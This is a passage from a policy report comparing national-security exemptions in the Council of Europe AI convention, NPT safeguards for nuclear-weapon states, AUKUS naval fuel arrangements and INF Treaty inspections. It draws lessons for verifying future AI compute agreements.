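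The reply is even weaker for signatories outside Europe. Countries must ratify the European Convention on Human Rights to join the Council of Europe, so it binds the 15 member states that have signed the AI convention, as well as all 27 EU countries, which are also members. It does not bind Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay, which have also signed the AI convention. CINGO foresaw this problem and concluded that the AI convention would have to include the European standards explicitly for them to apply to such states.

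Article 3.2 refers to "applicable" international law, and which law applies depends on the treaties each state has accepted. All five states have ratified the UN covenant, so they have obligations under it, but no court like the one in Strasbourg can give a binding judgment against them for breaching it. Article 3.2 therefore requires less of an American agency than of a British one, and outsiders have fewer ways to make the American agency comply.

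### What the other parties can find out

The convention has no inspectors. Its follow-up mechanism has an international part, the Conference of the Parties, and a national part, but neither provides much oversight of excluded activities.

The Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' own representatives, meets to identify problems, exchange information, recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. But Article 24 limits the report to what the party has done under Article 3.1, which covers public authorities and private firms. A party does not have to report whether it has relied on Article 3.2, the national security exemption, how often it has done so, or for what kind of system.

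The convention also lets each party decide how to deal with private firms, but the party must declare its decision, and the Secretary General passes the declaration on to the other parties. Norway declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private firms in full, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The convention requires no comparable declaration for national security, although a short one naming the agencies or types of system that a state leaves out would have revealed very little about their operations.

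Each party must set up or designate at least one domestic body to oversee compliance with the convention. The European Commission's summary describes these bodies as independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources they need. They oversee only obligations under the convention, and it imposes none on excluded activities. National law determines whether a parliamentary committee or commissioner supervises a country's intelligence services.

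The conference can still recommend how to interpret the boundary. It could advise, for instance, that police work against organised crime does not count as national security. It can also hold public hearings, where journalists or campaigners could describe systems that a government had left out of its report. Other parties could then ask the government why. This would only work if someone outside the government already knew about the system, and the government would have no duty to confirm that it exists.

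In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effectiveness, which is probably right for intelligence and defence. As a human-rights treaty, the convention can still do good in policing, welfare or border control even if it reveals nothing about the secret services. An agreement that limited how much compute each state could use for training would depend far more on what the exempt agencies were doing.

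### Signatures and ratifications

The convention's exclusions had not been tested in practice by October 2026 because the convention was not in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, the EU and five states outside Europe. Only the EU had ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

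The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. No EU country has signed individually, so the most likely candidates are signatories such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. According to LexBlog, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if the four ratifications had arrived in October 2026, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

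*What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, a political-science commentary in The Loop, takes the exemptions as a sign that UN efforts to govern AI may not produce a binding treaty at all. The slow ratification adds to that worry. If states would sign only once security and defence were excluded, one might have expected them to ratify quickly, but two years later none had.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, offers two explanations for slow ratification. The first is that ratification can require a vote in parliament, agreement between ministries and new legislation. The second is political. Once the convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties will begin to interpret it and form common expectations of what states should do. Governments may be wary of that for their police forces, welfare agencies and technology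 companies. They have much less reason to worry about their armies and intelligence services, which the conference has no power to examine.

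## Nuclear-weapon states' military programmes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Council of Europe convention has yet to take effect, but the exemption for military programmes in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has a long record. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since March 1970. Its nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (since succeeded by Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. They may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else to get them. Every other party promises not to acquire any. In exchange, the treaty protects the right of all parties to civilian nuclear energy and commits them all to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

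Article III requires only the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. These are the accounting, inspection and surveillance measures the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but not material in military uses other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards even at civilian power stations.

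The EU AI Act exempts a system because of its purpose, whereas the NPT exempts five states because they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The fixed date is hard to defend as fair, but it makes the rule easy to apply, since nobody has to decide whether a particular Russian reactor qualifies for the exemption.

### Why industrial states objected

Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Italy, opposed this arrangement during the treaty negotiations in 1967, mostly on commercial grounds. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, explains that they expected safeguards to interfere with the efficient running of their plants and feared that IAEA staff with access to their facilities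 and records would compromise trade secrets. DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary from a US defence programme that prepares sites for inspection, adds that these states objected to paying for expensive measures that their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would avoid.

Negotiators tried to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty and failed. By late 1967 the issue had become a serious obstacle to getting the major industrial countries to join. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. The United Kingdom announced a similar offer two days later. West Germany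 and Japan both publicly stressed how important the offers were to them.

The offers later became voluntary offer agreements, under which a nuclear-weapon state lets the IAEA apply safeguards at facilities the state makes available. These agreements addressed only the commercial objection. An inspection at an American power station puts its owner in the same position as a Japanese competitor, but has no effect on the size of the American arsenal. According to its preamble, the US agreement was meant to show other states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

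After the treaty took effect, a committee of nearly 50 governments worked out how safeguards would operate. It recognised that the American and British offers covered as many facilities as existed in all the states without nuclear weapons combined. Inspecting all of them would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, so Australia led a proposal for full inspections only at American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive for international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed it. The states that had complained of unequal treatment thus accepted that inspectors would visit only some of the plants on offer.

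### How the US agreement works

The United States signed its agreement with the IAEA in November 1977, and it entered into force in December 1980. The text, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reproduces, sets out this procedure:

1. The United States accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its facilities, except facilities "associated with activities with direct national security significance". The agreement does not define these words.
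2. The United States gives the IAEA a list of the facilities that have no such association. It may add facilities to the list or remove them "as it deems appropriate".
3. The IAEA chooses from the list the facilities where it wants to apply safeguards. It must use the same procedures there as at similar plants in states without nuclear weapons.
4. The United States may move nuclear material from one of these facilities to a place that is not on the list. It must notify the IAEA in advance, and safeguards on the material end when it leaves.
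5. The United States may also take a whole facility off the list. If the IAEA had chosen that facility, the notice must give the date and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside. In "exceptional circumstances" the United States need not give advance notice.

Several parts of the US government draw up the list together, according to *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants. When a company applies to build a plant, the NRC nominates the plant for the list, and federal agencies assess whether it has direct national security significance. The State Department sends the updated list to Congress and then, if Congress has no objections, to the IAEA. Every licensed facility is on the list unless the government has designated it as having direct national security significance. The NRC publishes its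 part of the list, so anyone can see which civilian plants are eligible.

The IAEA has no say in what goes on the list. The exemption is self-judging, and the words "as it deems appropriate" give the United States at least as much freedom as "which it considers necessary" gives a state under the GATT. The agreement provides for binding arbitration of disputes about its interpretation, so the IAEA could in theory complain that the United States had left out a purely commercial plant. But the "deems appropriate" wording would make its case weak, and it has little reason to bring one, since it inspects hardly any of the plants already on the list.

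The right to withdraw material also changes what an inspection can find. Inspectors in a state without nuclear weapons look for diversion to weapons, but in the United States they look only for withdrawals that break the agreement's terms, because the agreement does not limit how the country uses its nuclear material. The government could give notice that it was taking uranium from a listed plant to make warheads and still comply fully, though the IAEA would know from its accounts how much had left.

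The government has also removed facilities for ordinary reasons. In July 1983 it listed a new plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, that used gas centrifuges to enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The IAEA chose the plant for inspection the following month. Its inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The Department of Energy cancelled the centrifuge project in June 1985, and the government took the plant off the list after the nuclear material was gone. The two years of inspection suggest that inspectors can be given access to a technology even when it is secret.

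### Close to 300 facilities listed, about 20 inspected

The NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, last updated in December 2020, puts the list at close to 300 facilities. The IAEA had selected about 20 of these for inspection since 1980, 12 of them licensed by the NRC. By 2020 it was inspecting only one, a storage vault at the Department of Energy's Savannah River site. Four NRC-licensed plants, three that make fuel and one that enriches uranium, were sending the IAEA accounting reports on their nuclear material but were not being inspected.

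The commission's pages disagree slightly about how many licensed facilities the IAEA has inspected. Its page on implementing safeguards and NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* also give 12. A fourth NRC page, on the commission's role in safeguards, gives 13 for the years 1980 to 2005: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. None of the pages explains the difference, and all four have the same update date, so it is not because one is older. The longer count may list a dilution project separately from the fuel plant where it took place, but this is a guess. On either figure, the IAEA has inspected about a dozen of the more than 250 licensed facilities that have been on the list.

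In the first years, the IAEA's choices matched the commercial purpose of the offer. From 1981 to 1988 it changed its selection about every two years, each time choosing a different fuel plant and two power reactors. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting alone. Then money ran short, and from 1990 to 1993 it selected no American facilities.

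In September 1993 President Bill Clinton changed the purpose of the inspections by offering to place surplus military nuclear material under safeguards. The aim was to show that the United States was dismantling weapons and would not reverse the process. The IAEA resumed inspections in 1994, and the United States reimbursed the cost. At one stage, according to DTIRP, inspectors made monthly visits to four sites that held highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore narrow its own exemption, but in this case the United States chose which material to submit, and the inspections gave no information about the material it kept.

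Inspectors have visited few of the listed facilities because the IAEA has a limited budget and counting the fuel at a reactor gives little assurance about a country that openly has nuclear weapons. Secrecy is not the reason, since the United States has accepted that none of these facilities has a direct security role. The commission writes that the IAEA usually picks plants that are involved in international trade, that can help it develop methods for use in other countries, or that the US government has asked it to inspect. The IAEA had selected no licensed facility for inspection since 2010. A storage vault has no foreign competitors, so the commercial equality that Johnson promised now depends mainly on the four plants that send in accounts and on the IAEA's right to choose others.

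### The Additional Protocol's exclusion

In the 1990s the IAEA's members negotiated the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to safeguards agreements that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The United States signed its own version in June 1998, and it entered into force in 2009. Article 1.b of that version contains a separate national-security exclusion.

This exclusion is wider than the one in the 1977 agreement, which covers facilities. According to the U.S. Code's *Findings* on the protocol, which Congress enacted in 2006 as part of the implementing law, the United States may exclude locations and activities with direct national security significance and "locations or information associated with such activities". Under this wording, the government could let inspectors into a civilian laboratory but withhold a document there that would reveal information about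 weapons work.

Congress also found that the United States "will not allow any inspection activities" at excluded locations and will not declare any information about them, so the IAEA does not learn what the United States has left out. By contrast, when the United States takes an inspected facility off the list under the 1977 agreement, the IAEA receives notice of how much nuclear material was inside.

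The protocol still adds reporting on civilian activities. Since 2009, the commission has submitted several hundred entries for its licensees in the American declarations. Congress described participation as completely voluntary and said it was meant to show commitment to non-proliferation and to encourage other states, especially those without nuclear weapons, to accept their own protocols.

According to the NRC, the US government can keep sensitive components or processes out of view at the sites inspectors do visit, but the plant must then make a reasonable effort to let them collect the necessary data by other means. This is close to managed access. The United States therefore uses full exclusion for weapons work and partial concealment at civilian plants under one set of agreements.

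### What China and Russia open

On paper, the American offer is much broader than China's or Russia's. The United States agreed to list every facility without a direct security role. The Soviet agreement of 1985, which Russia inherited, and the Chinese agreement, in force since 1989, cover only the peaceful facilities that each government chooses to designate.

In practice the difference is small. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, used the IAEA's annual report to list the facilities that were under safeguards or held safeguarded material in 2022:

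| State | Facilities |
|---|---|
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant |
| Russia | One storage facility |
| United States | One storage facility |
| France | One fuel plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant |
| United Kingdom | One enrichment plant, two storage facilities |

China opened more facilities to inspectors than Russia did. Inspectors can learn more at its enrichment plant than at a store, where they only confirm that material is still there. Despite its long list, the United States had no more facilities under safeguards than Russia. These counts are a rough measure, because a single store can hold a great deal of material and the IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in the five states.

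The total for all five was ten facilities. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, gives the same total for both 2023 and 2024.

### What the IAEA can conclude

The IAEA summarises its findings each year in a Safeguards Statement. In the statement for 2023, it reported no sign that any of the five nuclear-weapon states had withdrawn material from safeguards without declaring it (IAEA 2024). The IAEA summary of the 2024 statement concludes that safeguarded nuclear material in selected facilities in these states either "remained in peaceful activities" or was withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow. The wording for 2025 is the same, judging by *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report on the Egyptian news site El Balad.

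The second half of that conclusion is compatible with military use. The conclusion would still be true if a state gave notice, withdrew plutonium and put it into a warhead.

The IAEA can say much more about other countries. In 2025 it concluded that *all* nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful activities, which requires finding no sign of undeclared material or activities. For another 63 states, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. It can draw neither conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states because, as NEI Magazine points out, it does not have access to all their nuclear facilities. It cannot tell how much nuclear material any of the five has, whether any has built a new plant for weapons material, or what happened to anything they withdrew from safeguards.

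Inspectors therefore do most of their work in states without nuclear weapons. In 2025 the IAEA carried out almost 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. If the number of facilities selected for inspection in the five nuclear-weapon states was still ten, they made up less than one per cent of those places, even though the five include the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals.

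### The effect on the spread of nuclear weapons

The treaty's main aim was to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, and the exemption did not defeat that aim. Five states carried out their first nuclear test between 1945 and 1964, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). Since the treaty took effect more than fifty years ago, three more have done so: India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Most governments and analysts believe that Israel also has nuclear weapons, although it has never confirmed this. Of these four, only North Korea ever joined the NPT, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003, before its first test. Agreements with 182 states put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards.

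The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a treaty can exempt the most advanced military programmes and still attract almost every other state. The small number of states with nuclear weapons does not prove that the treaty kept others from acquiring them. Some states may have gone without because they had American protection or could not afford a programme.

The exemption did little harm to the treaty's aim of preventing new nuclear-weapon states, because inspecting a country that already has nuclear weapons cannot reveal a new one. A nuclear-weapon state could still supply material or weapons to somebody else. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others get weapons, and the United States separately committed itself to report its imports and exports of nuclear material to the IAEA. The five nuclear-weapon states would almost certainly have refused a treaty that opened their weapons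 plants to inspection, and France and China stayed out until 1992 even with the exemption.

The result would have been very different if the treaty had capped the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states, because the exemption would have kept inspectors from seeing the activity they needed to check.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, maintained in June 2026 that the NPT remained an effective tool (*IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal*, The Korea Times, 2026). He is hardly neutral, since his agency verifies the treaty, but the small number of newly nuclear-armed states supports his view. The most serious current doubt concerns Iran, a party without nuclear weapons. The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material at Iranian sites that Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. El Balad reports that this material includes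 a large quantity of highly enriched uranium. Iran's material is subject to full safeguards under the treaty, so the exemption for nuclear-weapon states' military programmes did not cause this gap in verification.

### Unchecked arsenals and the charge of discrimination

The treaty has done much less about the weapons that already existed. It commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament but does not assign inspectors to check their arsenals. Foreign inspectors have counted some of these weapons, but only under separate agreements, such as the US-Soviet treaties on missiles.

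IAEA safeguards neither prevent nor record the growth of a nuclear-weapon state's arsenal. In April 2026 G7 officials expressed concern about the significant increase and modernisation of the Chinese and Russian arsenals, according to Infobae's *El G7 reafirmó su compromiso de garantizar que el régimen de Irán* (2026). They could not cite any IAEA finding, because the agency has no access to those programmes. It also has no access to the programmes of the United States, Britain and France, which all joined in the statement.

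The complaint of unequal treatment has lasted as long as the treaty, but its subject has changed. In 1967 critics talked mostly about costs and trade secrets, and the voluntary offers largely satisfied them. The present complaint is about disarmament, which more inspections at American power stations would not address. UNODA, the United Nations office for disarmament, describes a preparatory meeting in the summer of 2024 at which states without nuclear weapons expressed "growing frustration" at the lack of progress and doubted the nuclear-weapon states' commitment to their disarmament obligations.

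It is harder to say how much damage the resentment has done. The inequality probably helped to keep India out of the treaty, which it has long called discriminatory, and India went on to build nuclear weapons. The two review conferences before 2026 also ended without agreement, but disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine caused those failures, so they are weak evidence about the exemption. Hossain (2026), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife*, likewise linked the lack of results at the spring 2026 conference to wider conflicts between states.

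North Korea is the only party that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Resentment over unequal treatment may do more harm when the IAEA asks states to accept new duties, because a government can refuse to open more of its own sites while the five nuclear-weapon states keep theirs closed. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, 44 had no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2025. Many of the 44 have little or no nuclear material and may see no need for a protocol, so the figure does not show how many are refusing because of unequal treatment.

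## Nuclear material for submarines and the AUKUS negotiations

States without nuclear weapons may fuel submarines with nuclear material, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars them only from nuclear explosives. Their safeguards agreements with the IAEA follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, whose Paragraph 14 lets a state take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine. Diplomats usually call this paragraph Article 14, its number in Australia's and South Korea's agreements.

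According to Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official who has criticised the provision since the 1980s, Italy and West Germany were instrumental in getting the paragraph into the model in the early 1970s (*Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, 2025). Both were among the industrial states that had objected to unequal inspections.

### From notice to the return of the material

The procedure in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) has six steps:

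1. The state informs the IAEA that it intends to use nuclear material in a military activity that the treaty does not forbid.
2. It makes clear that this use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful use. Uranium that a state imported for its power stations on such a promise could not go into a submarine.
3. It pledges not to use the material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.
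4. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement. This identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
5. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports of it.
6. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material goes back into a peaceful nuclear activity.

The arrangement requires the IAEA's agreement, which the agency must give "as promptly as possible" and which covers only timing, procedure and reporting. The IAEA may not ask for classified knowledge of the military activity, and it does not approve the activity or have any say in how the state uses the material. It could therefore insist on better reports but could not object to the submarine itself. Because the IAEA must agree to the arrangement, paragraph 14 is not fully self-judging, though the state still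 makes the main decision alone.

The model does not define which military activities qualify. IAEA staff wrote to Rauf in August 1987 that they knew of no formal definition. They understood that most members of the drafting committee had wanted a narrow reading, under which enriching uranium for a submarine would stay under safeguards even though the fuel in the submarine would not. Rauf reproduced the letter in slides included in the IAEA's *Communication dated 1 June 2023 received from the Permanent Mission* (2023), the record of a workshop that China hosted in Vienna.

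Nobody has settled the question in practice. Canada requested an exemption between 1988 and 1990, according to Rauf's slides, but never concluded an arrangement. No other country had concluded one by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*.

### Fuel for Australia's submarines

Australia may be the first to finish. It announced the AUKUS partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States in September 2021 and plans to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. The first new submarine should arrive in the early 2030s.

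The summary of China's 2023 workshop put the fuel at "about two or more tonnes" of uranium enriched to between 93% and 97.3%. Those percentages are the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA measures such material in "significant quantities", a rough guide to how much a state would need for one nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, one significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. Taking the fuel as exactly two tonnes:

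- At 93%, it contains 2,000 × 0.93 = 1,860 kg of uranium-235, or about 74 significant quantities.
- At 97.3%, it contains 2,000 × 0.973 = 1,946 kg, or about 78.

Divided evenly among eight submarines, that is between nine and ten significant quantities each. The two-tonne figure is a rough estimate from a meeting that China organised, but even a quarter of that amount would be enough for more than a dozen weapons.

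By March 2023, Australia had formally asked the IAEA to open negotiations, according to an IAEA statement quoted in the *Working Paper on Nuclear Submarine Cooperation* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Australia and the IAEA are now working on the fourth step, the arrangement. *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, lists some of the topics, including the structure of the "material balance area", the zone for which inspectors track the material entering and leaving, and how to design the new facilities to be easier to inspect.

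The fifth step, declaring quantity and composition, could be the hardest to check. InnovationAus' *AUKUS meets ahead of non-proliferation conference* reports that Australia's partners have promised to deliver the reactors as "complete, welded power units" so that nobody can remove the nuclear material. Australia also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Welding the units makes diversion harder, but it also makes it difficult for inspectors to measure what is inside.

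Inspectors could avoid this problem by measuring the fuel before it goes into the reactor. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the record of a later workshop that China hosted, still left open whether the supplier would let them. If the supplier refuses, the IAEA's recorded figure will depend on what the three governments declare. At two tonnes, an error of about 1.3% in that figure would equal one significant quantity.

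### What the AUKUS partners promise

The three governments argue that the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty foresaw nuclear submarines and that paragraph 14 was written to cover them. They also maintain that the treaty allows transfers of uranium at any enrichment level, as long as the uranium is not for nuclear weapons and the transfer complies with safeguards obligations. Kitsell (2025), in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, adds that the British-Australian Geelong Treaty of July 2025 requires both countries to meet their non-proliferation obligations.

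The AUKUS partners promise more than paragraph 14 requires. They say the IAEA will be able to confirm, throughout the life of the submarines, that Australia has not diverted declared nuclear material or misused declared facilities, and that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. These are the usual aims of safeguards in a state without nuclear weapons.

The promise about undeclared activities is the easiest to believe. To turn reactor fuel into a bomb, Australia would need somewhere to cut open the welded unit and process the uranium, and the IAEA can look for such a place under Australia's Additional Protocol. It has visited sites connected with the programme and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. The promise about declared material is harder to reconcile with paragraph 14, since safeguards will not apply to the fuel while it is at sea. Keeping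 that promise would require voluntary measures, such as regular checks that each unit is still intact. The partners refer to a "robust package" of measures, but their statements to the Board do not describe it in enough detail for others to judge it.

### China's objections

In a 2023 working paper, China argued that the arrangement would set a bad precedent and open a "Pandora's box" if other countries followed Australia. It also concluded that the IAEA could not effectively supervise material inside a submarine reactor, because under paragraph 14 the agency would know the total quantity and composition of the fuel but could have no classified military information.

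The narrower point is stronger, because inspectors cannot tell from a declared total whether the uranium is still where the state put it. China also argues, less convincingly, that the IAEA would break its Statute by agreeing to an exemption, because the Statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. But an agreement on when inspections stop is hard to describe as "assistance" to a navy.

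China's own position affects how other governments receive these arguments. As a nuclear-weapon state, it can fuel its submarines without asking the IAEA, and it has an obvious military interest in Australia not having nuclear-powered submarines. But other states are also concerned about precedent. Delaflora Cassol and Revill (2025) describe an event that Indonesia convened in July 2024, during preparations for the 2026 treaty conference, because states disagreed about naval propulsion. A useful test from China's 2023 workshop is whether an arrangement would still be acceptable if the countries' names were changed, which helps separate its merits from the politics. Australia's good record is a reason to trust Australia, but it is little evidence of whether the same terms would be safe for a government that others trust less.

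### Where specialists disagree

Rauf considers paragraph 14 a loophole. He worries mainly that the IAEA would lose "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material has been. He also believes the exemption would create a two-tier system among states that are supposed to have equal obligations.

The opposite reading is that there is no loophole, because the safeguards agreements already provide for naval fuel and only the detailed procedures are missing. This is legally correct, since paragraph 14 expressly allows the exemption, but it does not answer Rauf's practical worry, because everything he fears could happen even if the paragraph is followed as written. Kwong and Dalton (2026) take a position between these two in *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, a Carnegie Endowment collection on Australia and Brazil. They treat naval propulsion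 as a source of risks that the two countries have to manage responsibly.

Participants at the 2025 workshop also disagreed about what the IAEA can do. Some thought its staff could develop a sound approach in direct talks with each country, adapted to that country's facilities. Others replied that the staff had never applied safeguards to a submarine. Participants generally agreed that the aims of safeguards should not change. One proposal was to use information barriers, devices that measure a secret object but display only a simple result, such as whether the uranium matches the declaration. China chose the speakers and wrote the summary, but it included views opposed to its own, which is some evidence that the division was real.

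### Who has to approve an arrangement

Paragraph 14 requires the agreement of "the Agency", and governments disagree about who that means. China wants all IAEA member states to settle the paragraph's meaning by consensus before anyone uses it, which would give every member, including China, a veto. The AUKUS partners reply that the IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, may negotiate directly and confidentially with each state, as it does on other safeguards matters.

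Both sides accept some role for the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. Grossi, the IAEA's head, will send the finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", but nobody has specified whether that means a vote to approve it or only a discussion. An earlier edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary provided for the Board's "prior approval" of any such arrangement, but the 2022 edition provides only for reporting it to the Board. The glossary has no legal force, but critics at the 2025 workshop took the change as a sign that the Board's role was shrinking.

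A Board vote on the finished text would be safer. It would give the members who have to rely on the arrangement a chance to reject weak reporting terms and, unlike China's proposal, would not give any single country a veto.

### The talks in 2026

Australia's talks produced no arrangement in 2026. *Agenda item 11* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's statement to the June Board meeting, reported that discussions had continued in Australia in March and were still going on. In September the partners again rejected China's criticism and described the arrangement as not yet agreed between Australia and the Secretariat, according to the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026).

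Brazil is holding parallel talks about a submarine it is developing itself. Its safeguards agreement is with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate, and Article 13 of that agreement provides for "special procedures" for naval fuel. Brazil submitted its first proposal for these procedures in May 2022 (Brazil 2022). According to the IAEA (2024), Brazil told inspectors which facilities would take part, including a prototype reactor on land, and what it considered classified. Brazil's approach sounds less like an exemption than Australia's, because Brazil described how safeguards could apply under its special procedures, whereas paragraph 14 is about not applying them. How much this difference matters will depend on what inspectors get to see.

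South Korea became the third case in September, when it formally notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) gives the mid-2030s as the target for launching its first submarine. South Korea plans to import uranium enriched to no more than 20% and make the fuel itself. The uranium would be far less enriched than Australia's fuel, and South Korea would have to enrich it much further to make a weapon. But a country that makes its own fuel handles the uranium at more stages before it reaches the submarine, so there are more places where some could go missing, though inspectors would also have a better opportunity to measure it.

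South Korea and the IAEA held their first technical consultation on 8 October and expect consultations to continue throughout 2027. At the November Board meeting, China's ambassador, Li Song, said that the Board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors the fuel. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that the United States answered that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate. Australia and Brazil were still negotiating.

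The evidence that other countries are following Australia is mixed. China can point to South Korea, but South Korea's programme moved forward because the United States approved it in November 2025, and Brazil's programme is independent of AUKUS. South Korea has chosen less dangerous fuel and approached the IAEA about a decade before its first launch, so a precedent could also encourage caution.

### Knowing the amount but not the use

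Under Paragraph 14, inspectors learn how much material a state has exempted but not what the state does with it. This division is sensible because other governments mainly need to know whether enough uranium for a bomb is missing, while a navy mainly needs to hide its submarines' movements and performance. A voluntary offer, by contrast, shows what a nuclear-weapon state has listed but not how much material it has left out.

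The disclosed amount is useful only if inspectors can check it, which they can do before the material leaves safeguards and again when it returns, perhaps decades later. By then the reactor will have consumed some of the uranium-235. How much depends on how hard the navy ran the submarine, which the navy may regard as secret. An exact figure for the returned material could therefore reveal something about how the submarine was used, so inspectors may have to accept some uncertainty in the final accounting.

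Paragraph 14 also sets no maximum on the nuclear material a state may exempt. A state may exempt two tonnes or twenty as long as it reports the amount, and other governments can only judge for themselves whether that amount is plausible for the fleet the state has announced. An AI agreement could similarly require states to report their exempt compute, the chips they keep outside verification on national-security grounds, and could add a declared ceiling.

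The method would protect less against misuse of exempt chips, however, because using chips does not consume them. If a state makes a bomb from submarine fuel, the missing fuel is evidence. After a forbidden training run, the state would still have all its chips, so an accurate count would not reveal the run.

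## Treaties that allow inspection of military sites

Several arms-control treaties allow foreign inspectors onto missile bases, into weapons depots and to the gates of arms factories. Navies, by contrast, keep inspectors away from working submarine reactors, so inspectors cannot track the fuel. The arms-control treaties limit military activity, so an exemption for it would leave almost nothing to verify. Their negotiators had to settle in detail what inspectors could look at.

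### Missile bases under the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Earlier nuclear agreements between the two countries had only limited the growth of their arsenals, according to a Brookings history of the treaty (2016). By June 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles under the INF Treaty, and the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846.

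Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and missile sites. Inspectors from both countries checked the lists at the sites and recorded 7,681 items, according to an official history that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Each side could then return to the listed sites at short notice. Article XI of the treaty, in the text from the Reagan Library (1987), allowed each side 20 of these inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Both countries used their full quota of 60 in the first three years.

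A chapter of the same official history, the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, describes how these inspections worked. A team of ten flew to an agreed airport, and its chief named the site only after they arrived. The host then had nine hours to get the team to the site's gate, even if it was more than 1,000 km away. The inspection could last 24 hours, or up to 32 if the host agreed.

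The treaty's inspection protocol, also reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, limited the search mainly by size. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage or launcher, but not inside anything smaller. They brought tape measures and scales, which the host examined at the airport. Their escorts operated the cameras and gave each side a copy of every instant photograph.

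The INF Treaty limited which sites could be inspected. Short-notice inspections covered only listed sites and excluded former missile factories. The treaty also barred all inspections of certain research launch sites. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director told senators that the inspections could not rule out hidden missiles on Soviet territory. To monitor unlisted sites, each side relied on its own satellites, which the other had promised not to obstruct.

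### Telling the SS-20 from the SS-25

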